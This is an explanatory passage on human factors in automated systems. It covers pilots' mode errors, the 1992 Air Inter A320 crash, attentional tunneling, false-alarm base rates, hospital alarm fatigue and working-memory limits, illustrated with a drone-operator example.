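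Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission that tested their knowledge of the flight management system. During an aborted take-off, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had been trying to follow the procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing. Some of the pilots who failed to disconnect the throttle could describe the active modes correctly afterwards. Sarter and Woods called this inert knowledge, meaning knowledge the pilots had but could not apply when they needed it.

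Other pilots had wrong mental models. When a controller told them to leave the automatic approach mode to avoid a collision, most knew only one of the several ways to do it, and 14 mistook at least one inappropriate way for a correct one. Several pilots entered a new target for the flight path without activating a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods compared this to talking to a colleague, who would understand a new target as a request to go there. The pilots seem to have based their model of the computer on their experience with people.

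Sarter and Woods filled the mission with events chosen to expose gaps in pilots' understanding, so the percentages do not show how often pilots lose track of modes on ordinary flights. The study is better evidence that trained pilots can have such gaps without knowing it, since routine flights rarely reveal them.

Sarter and Woods blamed both faulty mental models and displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to follow. Sarter again named inadequate mental models and poor feedback among the main contributors in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, a review of two decades of research. It is hard to say how much each contributes because people correct their models through feedback, and a pilot who never sees what a mode did cannot learn that he was wrong about it.

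### The crash near Mont Sainte-Odile

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The pilots had prepared for one approach while the controller expected another. They discovered the difference late, changed their plan to avoid a delay and accepted radar guidance to shorten the new approach. The captain briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at normal approach speed.

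The crew could give the autopilot either an angle of descent or a vertical speed. A button in the middle of the control panel switched between the two modes, and a knob further to the right set the number. Both modes used the same knob and the same small window.

| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the window | 3.3 | 33 |
| Meaning | 3.3 degrees | 3,300 feet a minute |
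| Effect of one click of the knob | 0.1 degrees | 100 feet a minute |
| Rate of descent on this approach | About 800 feet a minute | 3,300 feet a minute |

Either setting would be thirty-three clicks from zero, so a pilot would make the same hand movement in both modes. Letters in the window identified the mode, but they were a third the size of the numerals.

The autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, and the crew probably entered 33. The aircraft began to descend at the correct distance from the airport but at about four times the correct rate. About a minute later it hit a mountain in the dark, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard.

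Some instruments would have reassured a pilot who believed the descent was normal. The flight director, which shows whether the aircraft is following the selected path, had its bars centred because the autopilot was doing what the crew had selected. But there were also signs that something was wrong: the nose was unusually low, the aircraft was gaining speed, and for the last 40 seconds the vertical speed needle had turned amber and was at the end of its scale, which stopped at 2,000 feet a minute. The captain noticed only the speed, 28 seconds before impact. He extended the airbrakes but apparently did not ask why the aircraft was accelerating, so his picture of the descent did not change.

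The cockpit also made it difficult to check the selection. Pilots learned to make a selection on the control panel and confirm it on the main flight display, but that display did not show the selected angle or vertical speed. The airline had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system. In a computer simulation, such a system gave its first useful alarm about 18 seconds before impact.

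The investigators did not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. They drew up a tree of possible causes, eliminated branches with the flight recordings and other evidence, and kept three hypotheses:

- The crew believed the autopilot was in angle mode, either because they forgot to change modes or because they pressed the wrong button. An identical button next to the knob changed the altitude units.
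- The captain knew the autopilot was in vertical speed mode but mechanically entered the number he remembered from his briefing.
- The equipment was faulty. Either the mode button failed or the panel passed the wrong value to the autopilot.

The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls both kinds of crew error "quite probable" and an equipment fault "very improbable". The Commission's rough estimates of frequency fit this judgement. From incident reports, it estimated that crews made mode errors that went unnoticed for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. The known fault that corrupted the value occurred about once in a million. The Commission warned that reporting systems tend to miss cases, so neither figure is precise.

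Only the first hypothesis makes the crash a mode error, though people often cite it as one. Under the second, the captain knew the mode and entered a number without thinking about its units. A window that read 3300 might have stopped him, but clearer mode labels might not have. Under all three hypotheses, the crew then failed to notice what the aircraft was doing. The investigators attributed this to several factors besides the displays, including poor cross-checking between the pilots, a sudden rise in workload and too much attention to horizontal navigation. An errant mental model alone is therefore too simple an explanation.

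The investigators could not prove that the layout of the controls had caused the error, but they considered it a contributory factor. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) called for unambiguous units in the window and for the selected target to appear on the main flight display. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, the window now shows vertical speed in full, as -3300.

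### Complexity creep

Complexity usually grows through decisions that each seem sensible. In the talk that JPT reported, Endsley described buyers who choose a system with 15 features over one with 12 because they assume 15 must be better. Their staff then use a small part of the system and often misinterpret what it is doing. Sarter and Woods noted that manufacturers have to satisfy customers who want different things, and that the most efficient way to do a task varies with circumstances. One flight management system gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude.

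The number of features is the easiest part of complexity to measure. If a drone has six functions that can each be on or off independently, they can be combined in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and a seventh function doubles that to 128. If Endsley's features worked like this, increasing them by a quarter, from 12 to 15, would multiply the combinations by eight, from 4,096 to 32,768.

These totals can be misleading, however. A row of six light switches also has 64 combinations, but it is easy to understand because each switch does the same thing whatever the others are doing, so a person has only six facts to learn. The calculation assumes that the functions are independent, which is the case where the number of combinations matters least to the user.

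Interactions between functions are harder to learn than the functions themselves. If turning on a drone's night mode disables its obstacle avoidance, knowing what each function does is not enough. Six functions form 15 pairs, and 15 functions form 105, any of which might interact. Some interactions depend on circumstances, as at Bangalore, where the effect of selecting a lower altitude depended on how close the aircraft was to its previous target.

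The A320's controls show that a designer can reduce the number of mode combinations and still create a trap. The autopilot could steer by heading or by track over the ground, and descend by vertical speed or by angle. Of the four possible combinations, the designers allowed only two: heading with vertical speed, and track with angle. Pilots had less to learn, but the choice of steering mode also determined whether the autopilot treated the number entered for the descent as a vertical speed or an angle. The Commission of Investigation thought the captain might have stayed in heading mode because it made the controller's instructions easier to follow, and staying in heading mode also kept the autopilot in vertical speed mode.

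A system can also look more or less complex than it is. Using one knob and window instead of two of each made the A320's panel look simpler, but hid a difference that the pilots needed to see. Conversely, a panel with 40 clearly labelled buttons may look forbidding but be easy to understand if each button does only one thing. Hiding features in menus makes a system look simpler, but its modes and interactions remain.

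People also need longer to build a good model of a more complex system. The Commission of Investigation cited an estimate that pilots need some 800 flying hours on a new-generation aircraft to be clear about what they do and do not know about it. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. The investigators also cited an international database in which the number of accidents peaked when pilots had around 250 hours on the aircraft type. This is weaker evidence, because a count of accidents does not show how many pilots were flying with each amount of experience.

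People often cope with complexity by ignoring much of the system. Sarter and Woods found that pilots with less experience of automated cockpits tended to use a single mode or strategy in many situations, even when another would have worked better. This keeps their mental model small and may keep it accurate, but the model fails when the machine enters a mode they have ignored.

### Systems that learn

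The A320's autopilot followed rules that engineers had written, so a pilot with enough time could have looked up what it would do in each mode. Systems based on machine learning acquire much of their behaviour from examples. As Endsley pointed out in 2023, they have no distinct set of rules for a user to study, and even their developers may not know which features of a situation they rely on. Users have to build a mental model from experience. Researchers on rescue drones call machine behaviour that people cannot explain "enigmatic autonomy".

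One result is that the limits of the system's competence are unclear. Suppose a developer trained the drones' person-detection software mostly on summer images. It might work less well over snow, but the manual would contain no warning if nobody had tested it there. Endsley counts any use of a system outside the conditions of its training as a form of bias. She also discourages the words "intelligent" and "autonomous", because they lead people to expect too much.

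Learning systems can also fail in ways that people do not expect. The operator finds it harder to spot a swimmer half hidden by branches than a man standing on a jetty, so if the software finds the swimmer, she will naturally assume that it would find the man. But the software may have learned to recognise orange life jackets, and the man isn't wearing one. Slides from 2021 on the National Academies website list this sort of surprise as a kind of automation failure, alongside hardware and software faults. The machine does not do what the person expects because the person has the wrong mental model, even if nothing in the machine is broken.

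Updates can make an operator's correct mental model wrong. Suppose the old version of the software finds 90 of 100 people on land and 80 of 100 in the water, or 85% overall. A new version finds 98 on land and 76 in the water, or 87%. The developer can truthfully announce an improvement, but an operator searching a river now has a worse detector. If she relies on her experience with the old version, she will be too confident that a stretch of water is empty when the software finds no one there.

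A software update can change a system overnight, but people adjust more slowly. *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research* (Teichmann, Kaugerand et al., 2025), a theoretical paper on how people understand crises, notes that mental models normally change gradually as people gain experience. Endsley recommends refresher training when a system's capabilities change, but a trainer can only teach the changes that someone has found.

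The evidence that learning systems cause more errant mental models than older automation is still limited. Endsley's argument rests largely on research into conventional automation and on the nature of machine learning. She also cites Druce and colleagues (2021), who found that people readily adopt very inaccurate models of AI systems and that these models are "highly resistant to correction". That finding supports the claim that wrong models persist, but to show that learning makes the problem worse, researchers would have to compare people using learning systems with people using fixed ones. The National Academies committee listed this distinction among its research needs in 2022.

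Some of what Endsley wrote in 2023 about the limits of AI is now outdated, but her argument about mental models does not depend on AI being weak. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes, so its users have fewer chances to discover where their mental models are wrong.

### One demon or two?

Complexity creep and errant mental models are usually defended as separate problems because complexity is a property of the system, an errant model is a state of the person, and either can occur without the other. The list can seem to count one problem twice because complexity creep does much of its harm by producing errant models.

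People can form an errant mental model of even a simple device, such as a household thermostat with one dial. An ordinary thermostat only switches the heating on until the room reaches the set temperature. Many people turn it up to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster, but the room warms no faster and then becomes too hot.

Complexity can take up an operator's time and attention even when her mental model is correct. An engineer who wrote the software for a drone with 60 settings may understand all of them and how they interact. She still has more to check before each flight than someone with a simpler drone, and more to rule out when something goes wrong.

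This answer works only if the definition of complexity does not refer to the user's understanding. If complexity creep means adding features until operators can no longer understand the system, then by definition it cannot occur without poor understanding. Designers can avoid this problem by examining the features, modes and interactions directly, then separately testing what operators believe about them.

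The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The thermostat's owner needs an explanation or a better label, and removing features would not help because there are hardly any. The drone engineer needs fewer settings, and more training would not help her. When an operator has a wrong model of a complicated system, a designer may need to both explain the system better and simplify it. But an investigator should not assume that the complexity caused the misunderstanding, since the operator might have misunderstood a simpler system in the same way.

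## Attentional tunneling and misplaced salience: looking at the wrong thing

A drone operator who understands every mode of her system can still lose track of what it is doing by looking in the wrong place. She may fixate on one source of information, which is attentional tunneling, or her display may emphasise the wrong things, which is misplaced salience.

Suppose Drone 4's video shows an orange shape under a tree. The operator studies it for six minutes while Drone 2 drifts out of its search area. This is attentional tunneling, because she stays fixed on the shape without the display prompting her to. On another evening, a red banner flashes whenever a drone takes a photograph, while a failing motor produces only a small grey icon. She looks at the banner each time and misses the icon. This is misplaced salience, because she shifts her attention readily but the display draws it to the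 wrong place.

Swapping the banner and the icon would fix the misplaced salience, but it might not help with attentional tunneling, because an operator absorbed in a video may not notice a banner either.

Psychologist Christopher Wickens developed a model that helps distinguish the two demons. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* describes how the model predicts where people look from four factors: how conspicuous a source of information is, how much effort it takes to look there, how often they expect something new there, and how much the information is worth. Ideally, only expectation and worth would guide where people look. With misplaced salience, the most conspicuous information is not the most valuable. An operator who tunnels stays with one source when expectation and worth both favour checking another.

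A display can also encourage tunneling by making other information harder to see. In *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships*, Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues give the example of a screen that lets the user enlarge one drone's video until it covers the status messages from the others.

### When concentration becomes tunneling

People often have good reason to concentrate on one thing, and firefighters who helped design a rescue-drone system wanted to be able to. Under Wickens's definition, quoted in *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016), concentration is therefore tunneling only if attention stays in one place for "longer than optimal", given the expected harm from what the person neglects.

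An expected cost is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose Drone 2 is worth $10,000 and, in any given minute, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a problem that will destroy it unless the operator steps in. Ignoring it for a minute has an expected cost of $10, which is worth accepting for a closer look at what may be a drowning person. If Drone 2 has just reported a failing motor and the chance is now one in two, the expected cost rises to $5,000. It may be far higher if the drone is above a crowd.

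The value of looking also changes over time. The operator may learn a great deal from watching the orange shape for the first 20 seconds and almost nothing from the sixth minute. She begins to tunnel when she keeps watching the video even though another minute of it is worth less than a glance at the other drones.

Wickens's definition also covers fixating on a task or an explanation. The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed in 1972, were preoccupied with a landing gear problem and missed a sound warning them of their descent. Someone who has settled on one explanation for a fault may look at every display and still consider only the evidence that bears on that explanation.

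The test is hard to apply because, as with complacency, hindsight can make a reasonable choice look like negligence. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) cites French accident investigators who held tunneling responsible for more than 40% of casualties in light aircraft crashes. Hindsight is a reason for caution about that figure.

Experimenters face a similar difficulty. Begault and colleagues had people memorise sequences on a touchpad while listening for a spoken call sign. They gave positive feedback only for the memory task, and defined tunneling as a significant drop in the number of call signs detected. But someone who neglects a task that earns no positive feedback may be making a sensible choice, so a drop in detection alone does not meet Wickens's definition.

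### Pilots and the highway in the sky

Some of the best evidence on missed events comes from pilots using new cockpit displays. A synthetic-vision display shows a computer-generated picture of the terrain ahead, which is useful in cloud or darkness. Designers often add a "highway in the sky", a path drawn in perspective for the pilot to fly along. In a 2009 paper, Wickens and Amy Alexander linked these displays to tunneling. Pilots may follow such a vivid picture so closely that they stop looking out of the window.

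Experimenters can surprise a pilot only once or twice, so single studies of unexpected events produce little data. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) therefore pooled results from 26 papers on simulator or flight tests. The events included aircraft on the runway, warning lights and mistaken instructions from controllers. Each was clear enough to notice for a pilot who was expecting it and looking in the right place. Pilots still missed 32% of these events.

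| Display and event | Missed with the display | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Highway in the sky, events outside the aircraft | 45% | 22% |
| Highway in the sky, first surprising event outside | 55% | 33% |
| Head-up display, events outside | 36% | 27% |
| Head-up display, events inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% (difference not significant) |

The highway display roughly doubled the proportion of outside events that pilots missed. Hooey and colleagues attributed this to tunneling and to the time pilots spent looking down, since all ten studies of the highway had placed it on the instrument panel. Looking down can cause misses without tunneling, because pilots should sometimes look at a useful new instrument and will then miss some outside events even if they divide their attention perfectly.

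A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the windshield, so the pilot can read it while facing outside. In studies, pilots still missed more outside events with the display than without it, so looking down cannot explain all of these misses. The projected symbols may, however, have hidden some of what was behind them.

Expectation mattered about as much as the equipment. Pilots missed half of the first surprising events outside the aircraft but only 23% of later ones, after they had learned that such things could happen. Almost every such event on an ordinary flight is a first one, so the lower figure probably underestimates how often pilots would miss them. However, the miss rates may be too high because many of the studies tested pilots flying alone, whereas an airliner has a second pilot who can watch the runway. The pooled studies also differed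 in pilot experience and other ways besides the display.

Task difficulty may contribute more to attentional tunneling than a vivid display does. The dissertation *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025) varied both in a computer task that combined several jobs. Difficulty had the stronger influence on tunneling, but people neglected the competing task most when the main one was both difficult and compelling. If this holds in cockpits, making the display plainer without making the flying easier will remove only part of the tunneling.

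Salience can also help the operator. In *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, Iani and Wickens (2004) had 40 pilots fly approaches with a synthetic-vision display and gave them a second task on the last approach. How often pilots switched to that task depended partly on how conspicuous its cue was.

### The robot that wanted to go home

Pilots in those studies missed events outside the aircraft. Frédéric Dehais and his colleagues in Toulouse studied what happens when people miss a change in the machine they are controlling.

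In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) asked 13 French defence staff to operate a real ground robot from a closed room. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a black metal target with red stripes. The operator then took over with a joystick and steered close enough to the target to read a short message on each side. While the operator was doing this, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot began to return to base by itself.

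On the screen, the battery icon turned orange and a "Low battery" message appeared below it. The word "Supervised" flashed twice to mark the new mode, and the mission label changed to "Back to base". The operators had learned these signs in training, had practised the situation once, and knew they should let the robot go.

Nine of the 13 operators kept trying to read the target. Whenever they released the joystick, the robot rolled away, and they took over and drove it back. They said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them but that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. The eye-tracking data were consistent with their accounts. None of the nine looked at the battery icon in the 50 seconds they had, while the other four operators all did. The nine spent 95% of their viewing time on the robot's video, compared with 82% for the other four. Their heart rates were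 about 17 beats a minute above resting, compared with three for the other four.

Tessier and Dehais explain such behaviour as a vicious circle. The machine does something unexpected, and the operator puts nearly all her effort into overcoming it. She then misses the information that would explain the machine's behaviour, so the conflict continues. The control arrangement made this easy, because the joystick overrode the robot only while the operator was using it. Tessier and Dehais warn that when operator and machine can each take control from the other, they may keep doing so indefinitely.

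The experiment shows that trained people can miss a change they know how to recognise, but it is less clear which demon was responsible. An orange icon, a word that flashes twice and a changed label are weak signals beside a moving picture, and no sound accompanied them, so a designer could reasonably call this misplaced salience. The comparison between the two groups is partly circular, because Dehais and colleagues sorted people by whether they persisted, and anyone who noticed the battery must have looked away from the video. One group had only four people, so the differences between the groups are suggestive at best.

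*Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) had tested a remedy in the same scenario. Eight of the 12 people with the ordinary screen persisted with the target. For another 11 people, the computer stopped the robot and removed the video for one second when the battery event began. It then showed an explanation of the robot's behaviour for three seconds in place of the video, and for three more on top of the restored video. All 11 noticed the problem, and 10 let the robot go home.

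This treatment assumes that an ordinary alarm adds information without drawing the person's attention away from what she is already looking at. Nine of the 11 moved their eyes to another part of the screen during the blank second, before any explanation appeared, and five of them looked at the battery gauge first. This is good evidence that removing the video freed their attention, but removal may not have been necessary. A large message across the video, which the experimenters did not test, might have worked as well.

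The eleventh person understood that the battery was low but believed enough power remained. In an earlier flight simulator experiment, two of 13 pilots who received similar treatment knew the danger but decided to continue landing. No change to the display is guaranteed to prevent such a decision.

The two robot experiments may not be independent. They used the same robot, scenario and kind of volunteer, and Dehais and colleagues do not report whether any participants took part in both. Counting the eight of 12 and the nine of 13 as separate confirmations would be a mistake.

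### Detecting tunneling automatically

Blanking the video at the wrong moment could cause an accident, so Dehais and colleagues regard the method as a last resort for serious hazards. A computer using it would need to detect both that something was wrong and that the operator had missed it.

Eye movements are the most promising sign of attentional tunneling. In the robot experiments, people who tunneled looked at fewer parts of the screen and switched between them less often, and the eye-tracker also showed where their attention had stuck. Heart rate is less useful because it varies between people, responds to emotion and may change too slowly. Researchers have since trained a machine-learning program on eye and body measurements from 18 people to recognise tunneling.

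*Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction as a Marker of Visual Tunneling* (2019) takes a more mathematical approach. A signal is self-affine if its short-term fluctuations resemble its long-term ones after suitable rescaling. The researchers recorded the gaze of 13 people during simulated piloting tasks, measured its self-affinity and used the results to train a classifier. They designed the tasks to vary mental workload, which might or might not lead to tunneling.

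Programs in this line of work generally share a weakness: when trained on busy and less busy people, they may learn to recognise busyness rather than attentional tunneling. Even a perfect gaze record shows only that an operator has watched one drone's video for, say, six minutes, and whether that is too long depends on what is happening to the other drones.

### How automation makes both demons worse

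Automation lets the operator give more attention to one thing. When the drones fly themselves, she can study an orange shape for six uninterrupted minutes, which she could never do while flying one by hand. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) lists complacency caused by automation, compelling three-dimensional displays, and fault handling among the conditions that produce tunneling.

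It also makes her more dependent on alerts. Without the feel of the controls, she may learn of a weak motor only if something on the screen interrupts her. What she knows then depends largely on what the designer chose to make flash or sound.

A silent change of mode is the extreme case, because it has no salience. If a drone switches from searching to returning home without any signal, the operator will find out only if she happens to check. The robot's designers did provide a signal, but a word that flashes twice helps only someone who is looking nearby at the time.

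Sound seems to help, since people can hear a warning wherever they are looking. In the pooled cockpit studies, pilots missed 69% of controllers' mistaken instructions when these arrived only as text, but 38% when someone also spoke them. But a demanding visual task can make people miss sounds too. Begault and colleagues cite an experiment by Raveh and Lavie in which this happened even when people strongly expected the sound.

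Designers cannot solve the problem by making every warning conspicuous, because an alert stands out only when the signals around it are less conspicuous. A single fault may also set off several alerts at once, as a faulty sensor did in the 737 MAX accidents. Operators also respond less to an alarm that often sounds without good reason, however loud it is.

### Why accurate alarms are usually false

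An alarm can be accurate by its manufacturer's measurements and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose a program checks each drone for motor faults once a minute. It detects 99% of real faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. One check in a thousand has a real fault to find.

In 100,000 checks there will be 100 real faults, and the program will detect 99 of them. It will also give false alarms in 5% of the other 99,900 checks, or 4,995 times. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, will be true.

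The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(fault, given an alarm) = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

Here d is the proportion of real faults that the program detects, f is the proportion of healthy checks that give a false alarm, and p is the proportion of checks in which a fault is present. In the example, the proportion of alarms that are real is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.04995), or 0.019. About 98% of the alarms are therefore false, though people can easily misread a false-alarm rate of 5% as meaning that only 5% are.

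Better detection hardly helps, because even if the program caught every fault, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to about 17%. Designers who make an alarm more sensitive so that it never misses a fault usually raise its false-alarm rate.

As the drones become more reliable, each alarm is less likely to be true. If engineers made the motors ten times as reliable without changing the alarm, only about one alarm in 500 would be true. Operators would then have more reason to doubt each warning, which is another way Endsley's automation conundrum can arise.

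With four drones in the air, the original program gives the operator about 12 alarms an hour. If she spends 30 seconds on each, she will check alarms for about 25 minutes for every real fault she finds, and she isn't looking for the kayaker during that time. She also learns from experience that alarms mean nothing. If the errors are independent, there is a 46% chance that her first 40 alarms will all be false.

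The alarm is still useful, because a fault is 19 times as likely after it as before. Her response should again depend on both the probability of a fault and the harm it could do. If there is a 2% chance that the drone will crash, she may be justified in finishing what she is doing first when it is over an empty river, but not when it is over a crowd. However, the habit she forms with harmless alarms is likely to carry over to the dangerous one, especially if they sound the same.

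### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have the most experience with this problem. Alarm fatigue is the loss of responsiveness that develops when staff hear too many alarms that need no action. Shah and Senapati's (2026) review of continuous heart monitoring, *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, cites research showing that only 10–20% of clinical alarms require any intervention. Alarms in an intensive care unit may sound hundreds of times a day.

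Most of the remaining 80–90% are not necessarily false in the sense of the drone example. A monitor may correctly report a brief irregular heartbeat that needs no treatment. The nurse has nothing to do whether a reading is false or just unimportant, and so learns the same lesson from both. A better sensor would prevent false readings, but only a different alarm setting would silence true ones that don't matter.

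Shah and Senapati consider "conditioned inattention" more dangerous than deliberate dismissal of alarms. After thousands of alarms that needed no response, staff come to assume without thinking that the next one isn't serious. Some also silence alarms to protect themselves from the noise, which removes the warning for everyone.

The review also reports that many patients on heart monitors do not meet the accepted criteria for monitoring, which creates a base-rate problem. Monitoring a patient who is unlikely to have a dangerous heart rhythm adds alarms, few of which signal real emergencies. A hospital can therefore make its alarms more believable by monitoring fewer of these patients, without changing the equipment.

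Alarm failures kill patients, but it is unclear how many die because staff have stopped listening to alarms. Shah and Senapati report 98 alarm-related events of serious harm between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal, in the database of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2010. "Alarm-related" is broader than alarm fatigue, because it can include a flat battery, a loose connection or a monitoring station with nobody at it. The counts also come from reported cases and are more than a decade old.

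Shah and Senapati warn that hospitals which customise their alarms to reduce noise may miss real emergencies. In the formula, lowering f may also lower d.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking F-14 fighter. Agrawal and colleagues cite this as an example of misplaced salience. They write that investigators partly blamed the interface, which led an operator to confuse data from a military aircraft in the area with the airliner's.

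The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports some of this account. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a military code, and some reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The inquiry suggested that the military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The operator had not moved the area his equipment was interrogating to follow the airliner, so he could have attributed another aircraft's reply to it.

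That is plausibly an interface failure, but it is a poor example of misplaced salience because no conspicuous signal drew him away from a more important one. The altitude reports are a closer example. The displays gave altitude as a number, so a crew member had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. This made an important fact easy to miss, and the official review recommended improving how the system displayed altitude.

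However, the inquiry found that the combat system had worked as designed and that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. It did not treat the displays as the main cause. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had reason to expect an attack from the air. Wickens's definition of tunneling includes fixating on one explanation, which fits crew members who reported a descent while their own equipment was recording a climb. A clear indication of the climb might have broken that fixation. Nobody can tell from the recordings whether the captain, who had only minutes to decide, would then have held his fire.

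## Data overload, the memory trap and stress: exceeding what a person can handle

An operator can look in the right places, on a display that emphasises the right things, and still lose track of the situation because the job demands more than a person can do. Data overload occurs when information arrives faster than she can take it in, and the requisite memory trap occurs when she has to hold more in mind than she can. Workload, anxiety, fatigue and other stressors (WAFOS) lower both limits, so a job she usually manages easily may be too much for her when she is tired.

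Suppose the drone operator fails to notice that the battery is running low. If 30 other readings changed in the same few seconds, she needs fewer readings or better-organised ones. If she read the battery level but forgot it while answering the radio, the display should have kept it in view. If she has been on duty for 14 hours, she needs someone to relieve her, and a new display may not help much.

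### Data overload

Each of her four drones might report six values that change every ten seconds. That makes 24 values and 144 changes a minute. If she needs a second to read each change, she can read at most 60 a minute, even if she never looks at the video. An experienced operator skips most changes because they don't matter, but she has to know in advance which ones do.

Data overload depends on how data is presented as well as how much there is. A person can see the trend in a graph of 1,000 temperatures at a glance, but may need a minute to find it in a list of 50. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, gave some people a table of arrival times and deadlines for four simulated military drones, and others the same information as coloured timelines. People with the table had to cross-check many entries to find a clash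 between two drones' schedules, whereas people with the timelines could see it. The timelines did not make people significantly faster at dealing with a drone's problem, but only three people used each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

Designers can also send some of the information through another sense. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated car or drone while other vehicles closed in on it. They used camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where each vehicle was coming from, or both. For the drone, they rated their own SA at an average of 16.0 with the cameras and 21.5 with the vest alone. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements.

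Each vibration from the vest pointed out a hazard that people with only the cameras had to find for themselves. This, rather than the use of touch, may be why the vest helped, so arrows on the screen might have worked as well. The scores are also self-ratings, which Endsley's meta-analysis found to be a poor guide to what people actually know.

Wang and colleagues also found that people rated their SA lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. Other aircraft could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, while hazards to the car came from eight positions, all at ground level.

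Designers can add to data overload while trying to reduce another demon, for example by making each drone explain all its decisions.

### Working memory and the memory trap

In 1956, psychologist George Miller estimated that working memory holds about seven items. Psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that it holds about four, and that people reach seven by silently repeating items or grouping them.

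Both estimates count chunks, which are groups of items that a person already knows as units. The letters F, B, I, N, A, S and A are seven chunks to someone who sees no pattern in them, but two to someone who recognises FBI and NASA. Cowan's estimate probably suits the drone operator better, since battery readings form no familiar pattern and radio calls keep her from repeating them to herself.

People also forget what they are holding in memory. In 1959, Lloyd and Margaret Peterson asked students to remember three consonants while counting backwards, which prevented them from rehearsing the letters. After 18 seconds, the students recalled only about one set in ten. In 1962, Geoffrey Keppel and Benton Underwood found that people forgot hardly any of the first set they saw, which suggests that the forgetting came from earlier sets interfering with later ones rather than from decay, the fading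 of a memory over time. Interference is especially dangerous for someone who reads four similar battery levels every minute. She may remember 31% correctly but attach it to the wrong drone.

A designer can create a requisite memory trap by spreading related values over several pages. Suppose each drone has its own page, which shows its battery charge, distance from the launch point, headwind, height, signal strength and the ground it has searched. To find out which drone must turn back first, the operator needs the battery charge, distance and headwind for all four drones, or 12 numbers from four pages. If she works out each drone's remaining search time as she goes, she has to remember only four numbers. By Cowan's estimate, those four would still fill her working memory and leave no room for the police message about the east bank.

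A better display would combine some of the 24 values and keep the rest visible, so that she does not have to remember any of them.

| Values for each drone | What the display should do | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge, distance from launch point, headwind | Combine them | Minutes of searching left |
| Height, signal strength | Hold each separately | Two readings, each marked if it leaves its safe range |
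| Ground already searched | Hold it on the map | Shading along the riverbank |

Twelve of the values become four, which the display can show side by side. Drone 3 has three minutes left and Drone 1 has seven and a half, so the operator can quickly see which must turn back first. Battery, distance and wind can be combined because together they determine when a drone must turn back. Height and signal strength should stay separate because either can cause trouble by itself. If the display averaged them into a single "health score", a drone about to hit a tree might have an acceptable score because its signal was excellent.

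The map should also let the operator record facts that no sensor provides. If she can shade the east bank as soon as the police tell her they have walked it, she doesn't have to remember the message.

Combining values hides the assumptions behind the result from the operator. The three-minute figure for drone 3 assumes that it will use 3% of its battery a minute on the eight-minute flight home. If a stronger wind raises that to 4%, the flight will take 32%. With the 10% reserve, the drone needs 42% and has only 40%, so it should have turned back a minute ago. The operator therefore needs a quick way to see the wind and battery use behind the combined figure. Removing them altogether would avoid the memory trap but put her further out of the loop.

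### Stress and fatigue

Worry uses working memory needed for the task, and people under stress tend to check fewer things and reach conclusions sooner. Giora Keinan showed both effects in 1987 by threatening students with electric shocks while they solved multiple-choice problems. The threatened students more often answered before considering all the options, and they reviewed them less systematically. An operator in that state might accept the first orange shape as the kayaker's life jacket and call off the other drones.

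Difficult work can narrow a person's scanning too. *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty* (Ayala, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 18 inexperienced pilots landed a simulated aircraft in calm air and in high wind. In the wind, the pilots spent longer looking at the runway and checked the cockpit gauges less. This is weaker evidence about stress than Keinan's, because the view of the runway is more useful in wind, so some of the narrowing may have been sensible.

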